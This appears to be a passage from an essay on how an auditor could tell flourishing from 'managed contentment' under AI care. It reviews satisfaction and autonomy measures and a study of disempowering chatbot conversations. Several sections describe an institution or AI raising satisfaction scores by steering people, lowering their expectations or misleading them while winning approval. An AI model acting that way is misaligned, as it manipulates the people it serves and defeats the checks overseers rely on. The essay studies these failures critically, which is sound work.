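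A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a person rates her life by where it falls between the worst and best lives she can picture:

rating = 10 × (h − w) / (b − w)

Here h is how good Ruth's life is by some fixed standard, w is the worst life she has in mind and b is the best. If w is 0, h is 63 and b is 90, she answers 7. If b then drops to 70 because she hears less and less about other ways to live, she answers 9, although her life is as good as before. Conversely, an institution might lower her rating from 9 to 7 without harming her, by introducing her to people who live quite differently.

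Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that this sort of rescaling has misled researchers about whole countries. They corrected American data by combining people's ratings of their current lives with their ratings of the past. The corrected data show that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, about as much as GDP, health and education did. They also use rescaling to explain why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction as before the war. If reported satisfaction can stay about the same during an invasion, it might also do so when people lose their say over their own lives.

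People who get used to an improvement stop feeling better for it, whereas people who rescale still feel better but their scores no longer reflect it. In an earlier presentation of the work, Prati and Senik (2024) considered it very likely that both occur. An auditor looking only at the scores could not tell which had happened.

People also differ in how they use the scale. Analysts usually assume that respondents treat the steps as equal in size and that one person's 6 means the same as another's. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) tested such assumptions in long interviews about people's answers and found evidence that the scales are not straightforwardly valid.

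Average satisfaction scores can mislead if the steps between scores are unequal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* concentrates on the problem that nobody knows how the numbers relate to the satisfaction they stand for. Suppose everyone in one institution answers 7, while in another half the residents answer 5 and half answer 9. Both average 7, but if going from 7 to 9 is a bigger improvement in satisfaction than going from 5 to 7, the second institution's residents are more satisfied on average. If it is a smaller improvement, they are less satisfied. The share of residents who answer below 4 is safer to use, because it doesn't depend on the size of the steps. The OECD recommends publishing a share of that kind beside the average.

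There is also evidence that people use the scale consistently. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a contribution to an online discussion, cites a 2020 study by Prati and Senik themselves. Germans looked at nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time and chose the one most like their own life. Their choices closely matched the ratings they had given over the years, which would be hard to explain if the meaning of the numbers had been drifting. However, when a British household survey asked people whether they had become more or less satisfied over the past year, the answers correlated only 0.22 with their satisfaction scores, though faulty memory could explain that.

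So rescaling probably varies a lot with circumstances. The Germans could see how other people around them lived, which may have helped keep their idea of the best possible life steady. An institution that cares for people could influence that idea for all of them.

### Saying yes to a carer

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* explains that some people do this as a short cut, paying only superficial attention to the question. The Satisfaction With Life Scale is very vulnerable to acquiescence because it has no reverse-scored items, as PsyToolkit's *Satisfaction with life* notes, so agreeing with any of its five statements raises the total. Someone who marked "agree" five times without reading would score 30, enough for the highest band. Cronbach's alpha would not reveal the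 problem, because people who agree with everything increase the correlation between items, which raises alpha.

The best-known research on acquiescence concerns people with intellectual disabilities, many of whom depend on carers. Carol Sigelman and her colleagues drew attention to it in the early 1980s, and *Questioning the answer* sums up the supposed habit as "if in doubt, say yes". *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* reviews evidence that these respondents may choose agreeable answers whatever their true opinion, and that harder questions make this more likely. Abstract questions and complicated rating scales cause particular trouble, and asking people to rate their whole life from 0 to 10 is a very abstract question.

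Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki, who closely studied recordings of such interviews, objected to treating acquiescence as a trait of the people being interviewed. What looks like a habit of saying yes may depend just as much on how the interviewer asks. If so, an auditor may be able to reduce the problem by changing her questions. But the problem could also extend beyond people with disabilities to anyone answering questions about an institution they rely on, including Ruth.

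An auditor could reverse some of the statements to check for automatic agreement, but people with cognitive limitations find negative wording harder to understand. Photographs and other visual aids seem to help. Follow-up questions may not, because pressing people for more detail can itself encourage agreement, as Conrad, Davis and colleagues warn in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*.

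Someone who fears displeasing a carer has a reason to give a high rating even if she reads every question attentively. *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability* cites research suggesting that adults with intellectual disabilities may feel compelled to give the answers that authority figures seem to expect. *A thin line between consent and abuse* notes, in discussing its method, that interviewees may also be loyal to the people who support them. Loyalty seems more likely than fear in Ruth's case. After years of good meals and good company, she might feel ungrateful giving a 6. The single 0-to-10 question avoids simple yes-saying because it has no statements to agree with, but a loyal person can still give a higher number than she believes is right.

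Privacy should encourage franker answers, and the OECD recommends it. On average, people give the highest ratings by telephone, lower ones in person and the lowest on the web. The lower web ratings fit the idea that people are franker when no one is listening, although the difference may be small. But if Ruth received the web form on a screen supplied by the institution, in a flat full of its sensors, she might reasonably assume that the institution would see her answer. Nobody knows how many high scores come from politeness of this kind, and the same doubt applies to care-home residents who call themselves satisfied.

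### When the institution can raise the score

So far, nobody has been trying to produce a high rating, but an institution that expects an auditor to judge it by satisfaction has a reason to try. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A school can teach to the test for a few hours a day, whereas a caring institution would influence nearly everything that goes into Ruth's answer, from her breakfast to her idea of how other people live.

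An institution could raise the score honestly, with better food and quicker medical help. It could also schedule the survey for the morning after choir, or conduct it by telephone rather than online. More seriously, it could lower expectations by seldom mentioning people who live differently, and it could discourage Owen from taking on anything difficult. His abandoned dinghy and his quarrel with the reading group may each have lowered his score by a point or two at the time. Gently steering him towards hobbies he was sure to finish would protect the institution's average, but he would be deciding less of his own life.

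Even if developers mean well, a system they train on people's ratings will tend to repeat whatever raised those ratings before, including things the developers would have rejected had they noticed. Sharma and colleagues connect their work to "you get what you measure", a scenario the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2019. In their interpretation, people end up unable to see the state of the world accurately or to evaluate it by their own values. Satisfaction would then still be easy to measure, but it would no longer be much use as a check.

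A defender of satisfaction scores could reply that good care also raises them, and may often be the easiest way to do so. The auditor could also choose the survey's day, wording and interviewer. This would stop the tricks with timing, but it would not change expectations that the institution had spent twenty years shaping.

### Approval of disempowering conversations

The study of Claude users by Sharma and colleagues provides some real evidence about how people rate an AI that may be weakening their control over their own lives. They call a person situationally disempowered insofar as any of three things has happened:

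1. the person has come to believe things about the world that are false;
2. the person's judgments of right and wrong, or of what matters, do not reflect what they really value;
3. the person acts against those values, or someone else does so on their behalf.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her into thinking the forest was degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first even though she doesn't think they matter more. Or it could draft a public comment for her that didn't express her views.

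The word "situationally" makes the definition much narrower, because it limits the definition to how well people understand and act within their circumstances. Those circumstances can be very limited, so a prisoner could count as empowered. The definition is therefore relevant to endorsement and decision but leaves out alternatives and security. For example, Ruth could be well informed and act on her values but still have nowhere else to go.

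A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead to one of these outcomes, whether or not it does. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for disempowerment, but whether any occurs depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest, as the patient sees it. They do not count deference in itself as disempowerment, or the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS.

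The main sample came from one week in December 2025. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on such a short scale. The approval figures come from the separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations.

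| | Severe potential, share of conversations | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Apparent harm, share of conversations | Approval where harm appeared to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | Above average | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | Above average | None detected | Well below average |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | Above average | 0.018% | Well below average |

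Even at such low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness, compared with under 1% for software development. A caring institution would deal mostly with health, relationships and daily life, so the overall average is probably a poor guide to what an auditor would find there.

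The last column of the table is the most useful for an auditor. People who appeared to have acted on a false belief they had taken from the conversation still gave above-average approval. Most of them went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Approval was much lower where people's actions or value judgments seemed to have gone against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because the grader recognised this kind of harm largely by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will seldom give it a thumbs-up. Those who had been led away from their values without realising it would not have appeared in that group. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that people recognise, but they can miss the unrecognised harm that an auditor worried about managed contentment is mainly looking for.

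Sharma and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not know how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply. They probably undercounted cases of apparent harm, since a person who later regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. If the higher approval reflects a real wish to defer, some of these users were getting what they wanted even on reflection.

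They also ran an experiment that comes closer to Goodhart's law. Companies that train chatbots often use a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would prefer them. A Claude model wrote 3,600 sample conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. They then generated 32 replies to each and let a preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies barely changed. Selecting harder for a high score therefore didn't correct the problem, but it didn't make it much worse either, though the users' thumbs-up ratings might have led one to expect that. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so a model trained on approval alone might do worse.

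### How much a high score should change an auditor's mind

Suppose that 90% of people in self-directed flourishing would rate their lives 8 or higher, and that 85% of people in managed contentment would do the same. These numbers are invented. Suppose too that the auditor starts out thinking the two conditions equally likely. When someone gives a high rating, the probability that they are flourishing becomes

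0.90 × 0.5 / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.514.

The high rating has raised her probability that the person is flourishing from 50% to about 51%. A low rating would change it somewhat more, lowering it to 40%, because 10% of flourishing people and 15% of managed people would give one.

Asking Ruth again would not help much. If her monthly ratings were independent evidence, twenty high ones in a row would raise the probability to about 76%. But her twentieth rating of nine probably has the same causes as her first, so it adds almost no evidence.

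A large survey could distinguish an institution full of flourishing people from one full of managed people only if the auditor knew in advance what share of high ratings to expect from each, and if everything else that affects the answers were equal. With 2,000 respondents, the minimum that the OECD recommends, the first institution would have about 90% high ratings and the second about 85%. Chance would usually shift either figure by less than a percentage point, so the auditor could easily tell them apart under those conditions. But a change from telephone to web, or a small shift in what people picture at the top of the ladder, could wipe out a difference of five points. If the second institution worked on its scores until 95% of managed people gave high ratings, a high rating would lower the probability of flourishing to just under 49%.

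Satisfaction scores are much better at finding neglect than at certifying good care. Suppose an institution cares for 2,000 people and neglects 200 of them. If 30% of the neglected still give high ratings, the lower ratings from the other 140 can help reveal the neglect.

| Condition | People | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed flourishing | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Managed contentment | 900 | 765 | 135 |
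| Neglect | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,635 | 365 |

One resident in ten suffers neglect, including 38% of those who gave low ratings and under 4% of those who gave high ratings. An auditor who visited only the 365 residents who gave low ratings would find 140 of the 200 neglected residents, but she would find none if she made no visits because 82% of residents had given high ratings.

Low ratings are also harder to fake, because shrunken wants, politeness and pressure from the institution mostly push scores upwards. But a low rating doesn't show what is wrong. The person may be grieving or depressed while receiving excellent care, or may have just discovered how other people live and begun to want more. If Owen had answered 4 in the month he gave up on the dinghy, the auditor should have gone to see him, though she might have found nothing for the institution to put right.

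## How self-determination theory measures autonomy

The auditor could ask Ruth how much she feels her life is her own, instead of how satisfied she is. Researchers in self-determination theory have been writing and testing questions like that since the 1980s. They count autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling close to other people).

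### Willingness and independence

*The index of autonomous functioning* (Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan, 2012) defines autonomy as regulation by the self. People act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing and it fits their values and interests. The opposite is control, which includes rewards, threats, social pressure and the pressure people put on themselves through guilt or shame. It doesn't matter who had the idea. If a friend suggests joining a choir and Ruth wholeheartedly endorses the idea, her joining is as autonomous as if she had thought of it herself.

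On this definition, people can depend on others or manage alone, and do either willingly or unwillingly. One woman may let her daughter handle her money because she prefers it, and another because the daughter insists. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) cites studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that separated whether the adolescents or their parents made the decisions from how willingly the adolescents went along. In this line of research, willingness has been more closely related to well-being than independence has.

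This suits an audit of people who all depend on one institution. It also means the monk who still endorses his vow of obedience counts as autonomous. But it makes Ruth harder to assess, because anything she does at the institution's suggestion counts as autonomous once she endorses it.

The theory also claims that people need autonomy even if they don't much care for it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Students who felt more autonomous reported greater well-being, and the relationship was about as strong among those with little desire for autonomy as among those with a lot. Because the study used questionnaires answered by young people, it cannot show how a lifetime without autonomy would affect someone who never missed it.

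In self-determination theory, the need for autonomy is a need for an experience. *Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) describes autonomy as "the experience of volition and willingness". Ruth may have plenty of that experience although the institution sets the course of her life, so even if everyone needs autonomy, the theory gives no reason to expect her to become unhappy.

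### The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale

This scale, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same article, has become the most widely used measure of the three needs. It has 24 statements, eight for each need, which people rate from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true). Four of the autonomy statements are about satisfaction (for example, "I feel my choices express who I really am"), and four are about frustration (for example, "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations"). Averaging each set gives one score for autonomy satisfaction and one for autonomy frustration.

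Researchers measure autonomy satisfaction and frustration separately because a person can lack autonomy without anyone pressuring them. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's introductory page for the questionnaire, *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, gives the example of a child who has no particular interest in a school task but isn't doing it against their will. Frustration involves pressure or conflict, so it implies low satisfaction, but low satisfaction doesn't imply frustration.

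The two scores also seem to predict different things. Chen and colleagues found that satisfaction of each need helped predict well-being, while frustration helped predict ill-being. The 2025 study *The bare necessities* found that employees needed both high satisfaction and low frustration of autonomy to be doing well.

Separate scores for autonomy satisfaction and frustration could help an auditor distinguish residents who would look the same on a single score. Suppose one man scores 2 on both. Nobody forces him to do anything, but little of what he does feels like his own. Another man scores 4 on both because he chooses freely in much of his life and feels coerced in the rest. If the auditor reversed the frustration scores and averaged everything, both men would get 3, even though the first may need more options he cares about and the second may need less interference.

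Kuźma, Szulawski and colleagues (2020), in *Polish Adaptation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, report typical validation figures. Among 272 adults, Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for autonomy satisfaction and 0.85 for autonomy frustration. When 158 students answered twice, about four weeks apart, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the six subscales. The researchers also used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Six groups fitted the answers somewhat better than three, with satisfaction and frustration separate for each need. Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, found support for the same six-part structure among 76,597 people in 32 countries.

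Other psychologists doubt that the frustration half of the scale measures anything separate from satisfaction. Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales*, concluded that the scale probably does not validly measure need frustration. Payne and Schimmack (2025) similarly argue that it measures three needs, each running from frustrated to satisfied, and that users should not draw conclusions from differences between the satisfaction and frustration scores.

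Every satisfaction statement is favourable and every frustration statement unfavourable, so the answers could fall into two groups just because some people agree readily and others dislike complaining. A large sample doesn't remove that possibility. In the Polish data, autonomy satisfaction correlated −0.34 with autonomy frustration, which fits the moderate negative correlation the theory predicts between satisfaction and frustration. But it correlated 0.73 with competence satisfaction, which suggests that a high autonomy score may partly reflect a general habit of describing one's life favourably.

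The mixed wording is useful whichever side is right. A resident who marks 5 for everything, perhaps to please a carer, would get the highest score for both freedom and coercion, so the auditor would know to disregard the answers.

*Psychometric Properties of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* reports a test of a version for people with intellectual disabilities, using 186 adults whose disabilities were mild to borderline. Alpha was 0.92, and people's combined autonomy scores correlated 0.81 with their scores two weeks later. The scores were also related, as expected, to a self-determination measure from another questionnaire. If the researchers reversed the frustration items before calculating alpha, as is usual, indiscriminate agreement would have lowered it, so 0.92 is mild evidence against yes-saying. These results don't cover people with severe disabilities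 or the retired teacher with dementia, whose answers might change between morning and evening.

### The Index of Autonomous Functioning

Weinstein and colleagues wanted to measure how autonomously a person tends to live in general. Their index has three parts:

- Authorship is the sense that one's actions come from one's own values.
- Interest-taking is the habit of reflecting openly on one's feelings and reasons.
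- Susceptibility to control is the tendency to act from pressure, including pressure one puts on oneself.

The researchers began with 198 statements, which 1,432 people rated online from 1 to 5. They discarded 90 because the answers were too lopsided or varied too little. Five experts then judged how well each remaining statement reflected autonomy and which of the three parts it belonged to, leaving 68. Factor analysis reduced these to 15, five for each part. In a second sample of 1,005 people, a three-part model fitted the answers well and a one-part model fitted poorly.

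The total is authorship plus interest-taking minus susceptibility to control, using the average answer for each part, so it can range from −3 to 9. The average total in the first sample was about 5. Two very different people can get the same total. In an invented example, Ruth scores 4.4 for authorship, 2.0 for interest-taking and 1.4 for susceptibility to control, while Owen scores 4.0, 4.2 and 3.2, so both total 5.0. Ruth feels little pressure and seldom wonders why she does things, while Owen often wonders why he does things and worries about what people think of him.

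That scale-building work was the first of seven studies. In the second, with 91 students, the index correlated 0.64 with satisfaction of the need for autonomy and more weakly with broad personality traits such as extraversion. The third, with 115 students, compared the index with an older autonomy scale and with a measure of how hard people try to make a good impression. In the fourth, 160 students answered three times over six months, and their scores were very stable (reliability 0.86). The index was unrelated to a scale that mainly measures detachment from one's parents (a correlation of −0.02), which supports the claim that autonomy differs from independence.

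Two diary studies followed. In one, 342 adults kept diaries for a week, and those with higher scores reported more vitality and less stress. In the other, 132 students described their most important activity each day, and high scorers were less likely to say they had no choice about it. In the last study, 190 students solved word puzzles in pairs and then pulled up chairs to discuss the experiment. Those with higher scores sat closer to their partners. Weinstein and colleagues note that the last study was the only one of the seven that did not rely heavily on self-reports, and that most of the samples were students, largely in the West.

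The correlations for the separate parts are more useful to an auditor than the total:

| Part | Sample statement | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with making a good impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | "My decisions represent my most important values and feelings" | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Interest-taking | "I often reflect on why I react the way I do" | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Susceptibility to control | "I believe certain things so that others will like me" | −0.38 | −0.37 |
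| Total | | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Interest-taking is the part least related to satisfaction and is almost unrelated to wanting to look good, so general contentment is least likely to inflate it. But it measures reflection, which is different from self-direction. A thoughtful prisoner could score 5 for interest-taking, while someone who knows what she wants may see little point in investigating her feelings and score low.

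The index's stability is also a drawback for auditing. Weinstein and colleagues designed it to capture a lasting disposition, which depends partly on upbringing. An auditor wants to know how the institution is affecting people, and a score that hardly changes in six months may be slow to show that care has improved or got worse.

### The Relative Autonomy Index

The Relative Autonomy Index measures autonomy in particular activities, so Ruth could get one score for choir and another for where she lives. Richard Ryan, Edward Deci, Valery Chirkov and other psychologists developed it from the theory's account of motives. People rate how well each of several reasons explains why they do something. The researcher then adds up the ratings, weighting autonomous motives positively and the rest negatively.

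One version uses four kinds of motive. Ruth might go to choir because she loves singing (intrinsic), because she believes it is worth doing (self-chosen), because someone would be upset if she stopped (pressured), or for no reason she can name (absent). The formula is:

index = 2 × intrinsic + 1 × self-chosen − 1 × pressured − 2 × absent

With answers from 1 to 7, the result can run from −18 to 18. Here are invented answers from Ruth about choir and from Owen about teaching chess:

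| Motive | Weight | Ruth's answer | Ruth's points | Owen's answer | Owen's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +2 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| Self-chosen | +1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Pressured | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Absent | −2 | 2 | −4 | 1 | −2 |
| Index | | | 12 | | 12 |

Ruth and Owen tie again, although Owen is much surer that what he does is worth doing. Ruth's score matches his because enjoyment counts double. If all four motives counted equally, Ruth would score 7 and Owen 8. The double weighting follows from the theory, which treats doing something for its own sake as the clearest case of autonomous behaviour. It is awkward for an auditor, because a caring institution that predicts people's tastes well will be especially good at providing things they enjoy.

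Researchers who use any such weights assume that the motives lie along one continuum, from least to most autonomous. In 2014, Chemolli and Gagné analysed questionnaires about motivation at work and in education, found little evidence of a single continuum, and argued that researchers should stop using the combined index. Sheldon and colleagues defended the continuum in 2017, using a new questionnaire with American and Russian samples. The motives fell in the expected order, but a simple total, which counts each kind of motive equally, worked better than a weighted one.

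A survey in Chad provides some evidence both for and against a continuum of motives. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, expected people's answers to separate into three kinds of motive: external (reward or coercion), introjected (pleasing others or avoiding blame) and autonomous. In most areas of life, neighbouring motives correlated more strongly than distant ones, as they would on a continuum. But the answers formed at most two groups, one for autonomous motives and one for external and introjected motives. People ranked in almost the same order whether the index used two groups or three, with correlations of at least 0.95.

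So the dispute may matter little when comparing large numbers of people, but more when assessing Ruth. An auditor could avoid most of it by reporting the score for each motive beside the total. Ruth's 3 for "self-chosen" would then be visible, and the auditor could ask her about it.

### Women's autonomy in Chad and Delhi

Surveys of women's empowerment often ask who makes the decisions at home. Vaz and colleagues point out that the answers don't show whether a woman wants to make those decisions. One woman may leave large purchases to her husband because they bore her, while another may do so because her husband would be angry if she interfered. The index can distinguish between these two cases, which is why Vaz and colleagues included it in a national survey of 6,232 women and 3,365 men in 2012.

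People rated their reasons from 1 to 4, and the usual weights were −2 for external motives, −1 for introjected ones and +3 for autonomous ones. Vaz and colleagues give the example of Miriam, who works in a factory for the salary and because her family wants her to, and finds the job dangerous and boring. She answers 4 for external motives, 3 for introjected ones and 1 for autonomous ones, so her score is −8 − 3 + 3 = −8, close to the minimum of −9. Because the data showed only two kinds of motive, they used weights of −3 and +3 for their main results.

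On average, women's reasons were less autonomous than men's in every area the survey compared except major household purchases. The gap was largest for housework and employment. The autonomy index correlated only weakly with other measures of well-being, never above 0.25, and had no positive relationship with overall life satisfaction. Women who did housework or joined groups for more autonomous reasons were slightly less satisfied with life. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been a poor guide to autonomy in Chad, at least as this index measures it.

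Similarly, men without jobs tended to be less satisfied with their lives the more autonomous their reasons for not working were. Vaz and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, that men who have been out of work for a long time may adapt to it and come to describe it as their own choice. This possibility should worry an auditor in a world where nobody needs people's work, because the index might record a way of life as autonomous when people have merely stopped resisting it.

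In *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy*, Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta (2026) surveyed 600 married women in Delhi in 2018. All came from middle- or high-income households, so money was not the obstacle to their autonomy, and their situation was closer to life under generous care. The index was adapted to the women's lives, with questions about cooking, having a job, living with in-laws, asking permission to go out, and attending kitty parties, which are women's savings clubs. This time the answers separated into external, introjected and autonomous motives. Women with paid jobs scored much higher than those without. Of the women who were unemployed or did unpaid household work, 62% fell in the lowest band, compared with 10% of those with private-sector jobs.

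Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta conclude that women mostly had autonomous reasons for their decisions about employment, large purchases and having children, and external reasons for their decisions about cooking and asking permission to go out. This is believable, but the evidence is indirect. They inferred the main motive in each area from how much of the variation in answers it accounted for, which shows where women differ from one another rather than which motive is strongest on average.

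The weights were also different, at −3, −2 and +3. A woman who gave the middle answer, 3, to one statement of each kind would score −9 − 6 + 9 = −6. With the three weights from Chad, equal answers always give 0. A negative score in Delhi therefore does not necessarily mean that pressure outweighs a woman's own reasons, and the raw scores from the two studies are not comparable.

In Delhi, unlike in Chad, women with higher autonomy scores reported greater well-being, even after Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta allowed for income, education and other circumstances. They warn that autonomy could influence well-being or well-being could influence autonomy. The contrast suggests that the relationship between autonomy and satisfaction depends on where people live, how researchers word the questions, or both. An auditor shouldn't assume that either result would hold under AI care.

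Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta also developed what they call an ambient measure, which covers a woman's family, friends and use of resources. It includes facts that a satisfaction survey would miss. For example, 51% of the women owned a car or motorcycle, but only 35% could drive. Only 24% had been out without family supervision, other than for work, in the previous six months. Overall, women with more freedom of this kind scored slightly lower on the index. The correlation was −0.21 for access to and use of resources, and weaker for family and friends.

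Interviews with twenty of the women suggest one reason. Many, including some who had chosen their own husbands, spoke of compromise and frustration. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta interpret frustration as a sign that a woman has noticed what she lacks, and ask whether anyone can gain autonomy without first feeling its absence. Another woman said she didn't need her husband's permission because she never did anything that made him uncomfortable. She might honestly report feeling no pressure. Ruth's position is similar, except that she has never had to learn what the institution would dislike.

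### What an auditor would gain

These instruments measure something other than life satisfaction. The Index of Autonomous Functioning has a correlation of 0.45 with life satisfaction, which means that the two scores share only about a fifth of their variation. In Chad, the relationship between autonomy and life satisfaction disappeared. An auditor who used these instruments could find people who rate their lives highly but feel that they are obeying orders. She could also identify which parts of their lives are affected by calculating separate relative autonomy scores for meals, friendships and housing. That would be a substantial improvement, because a lot of poor care involves pressure that people can feel and would report if asked.

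The instruments mostly measure endorsement, the first of the four conditions for a self-directed life. They measure decision only indirectly and provide little information about alternatives or security. Someone may feel a sense of choice because she has many options or because she has never looked for more than one. The answers are also all self-reports, and researchers in care homes have often found that self-reports differ from what observers see.

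*Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* (2024), a review of 31 scales, distinguishes measures of how people feel from measures of whether the people around them support or obstruct their needs. Someone in supportive surroundings may still feel unsatisfied, so an auditor could ask Ruth both whether the institution gives her choices and whether she feels free. But every scale in the review is a self-report, so the auditor would still be relying on Ruth's impression of the institution.

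Skilful steering is a harder problem, because the person's answers may be sincere. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe internalisation, the process by which people adopt values and activities that others encourage. It works best when people feel capable and free of pressure, and have a genuine bond with whoever is encouraging them. Good teachers and parents rely on this, and so could a caring institution that wanted Ruth to choose choir over moving to the coast. If it was warm and patient and never insisted, she might come to prefer choir and truthfully say that the decision was hers, and all three instruments would then give her a high score.

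A defender of the theory could reply that full autonomy requires reflection, which is why the index includes interest-taking, and that people may reject values someone else has planted when they reflect on them. That is a fair reply if the person has something to reflect on, but Ruth can't learn from the statements how her weeks came to look as they do. The auditor could explain that the institution used predictions about her to choose choir and the three women at lunch, then ask the same questions again. If her scores fell sharply, her earlier endorsement had depended on her not knowing. If they stayed the same, she might approve of the arrangement, or the institution might also have influenced what she thinks is worth objecting to.

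## Felt autonomy and actual autonomy in care homes and in AI use

Whether an auditor can trust Ruth's answers to such questions depends on how closely felt autonomy follows actual autonomy. To learn this, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Care homes are a good place to do so because a home's rules determine much of what residents can do, and outsiders can ask what the rules are. Philippe and Vallerand (2008), in *Actual environments do affect motivation and psychological adjustment*, say that people who tend to act autonomously may see support for their autonomy wherever they live, which is a reason not to rely on residents' impressions alone.

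### Eleven nursing homes

Philippe and Vallerand recruited 126 residents, aged 65 to 96, from 11 nursing homes. To measure actual autonomy, a research assistant interviewed the head nurse of each home about 13 features:

- how freely residents could have visitors and go away on holiday;
- whether bedrooms were private, and whether residents could decorate them and look after an animal;
- whether residents could choose when and where to have lunch;
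- what activities they could choose from, and whether they could help with common tasks or start things themselves;
- whether the home had outdoor areas, and how much freedom its layout and appearance suggested;
- how supportive the staff were.

Three psychologists then read the assistant's notes and rated every feature from 1 (not supportive of autonomy at all) to 9 (extremely supportive). The homes' average ratings ran from 3.30 to 6.93, with a mean of 5.18. The psychologists agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 out of a possible 1. But they all knew self-determination theory well and read the same notes, so their agreement doesn't show that the notes were accurate. A head nurse knows the rules of her home, but she may not know how the night staff apply them, and she has some reason to describe the home favorably.

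To measure felt autonomy, the researchers asked residents to rate four statements about their freedom on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.23, close to the maximum, while the typical home scored near the middle of the psychologists' scale. The two scales have different units, so this doesn't prove that anyone overstated their freedom, but ratings this high leave little room for differences to show at the top of the residents' scale.

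Among the 83 residents still in the study a year later, felt and actual autonomy had a correlation of 0.46. If Ruth had lived in one of these homes and answered 7 to all four statements, the best guess at her home's rating would have been about 5.6. If she had averaged 5.2, it would have been about 4.7. Either guess would be wrong by a point or more about a third of the time, and the highest- and lowest-rated homes were less than four points apart.

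The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the four statements had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.71. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures would raise the correlation to about 0.56. Actual autonomy was also scored for each home rather than each resident, so a resident who could not get out of bed had the same score as one in the same home who walked to the shops.

The correlation could also overstate how well people judge their own autonomy. Three of the four statements were about the home or its staff, such as whether residents had free access to its rooms, so residents were partly describing the same facts as the head nurse. Ruth could correctly report that she has free access to the rooms and still be wrong about who makes the decisions in her life. Philippe and Vallerand acknowledge that their scale may measure perceived support for autonomy as well as autonomy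 itself.

### What happened a year later

Self-determination theory predicts that a home that supports autonomy will make residents feel more autonomous, which will make their motivation more self-determined, which will improve their psychological adjustment. Philippe and Vallerand measured adjustment at the start and a year later by combining scales for depression, life satisfaction, meaning in life and self-esteem. At the second visit they also asked residents why they did things in six areas of life, including health, religion and leisure, and weighted the answers the same way as Ruth's reasons for going to choir.

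| | Felt autonomy at the start | Self-determined motivation a year later | Adjustment a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual autonomy in the home | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Felt autonomy at the start | | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Self-determined motivation | | | 0.62 |

These correlations support each step of the chain, and Philippe and Vallerand's statistical model of it fitted the data well. But the effect along the whole chain is small. Multiplying the three correlations gives 0.46 × 0.31 × 0.62 ≈ 0.09. The researchers' own 95% interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.002 to 0.024, only slightly above zero.

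The top row of the table fits the theory less well. Residents of freer homes had no more self-determined motivation a year later than residents of stricter ones, and were no better adjusted. Philippe and Vallerand calculate that felt autonomy carried 76% of the total effect of actual autonomy on motivation, but that share is hard to interpret when the raw correlation is −0.03. Something else about the freer homes may have cancelled the benefit, or the sample may have been too small to detect it. With 83 people, an observed correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true one from about −0.27 to 0.16. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because actual autonomy varied only between homes and there were only 11 homes. When the researchers analysed the data at the level of homes, some of the steps were no longer statistically significant.

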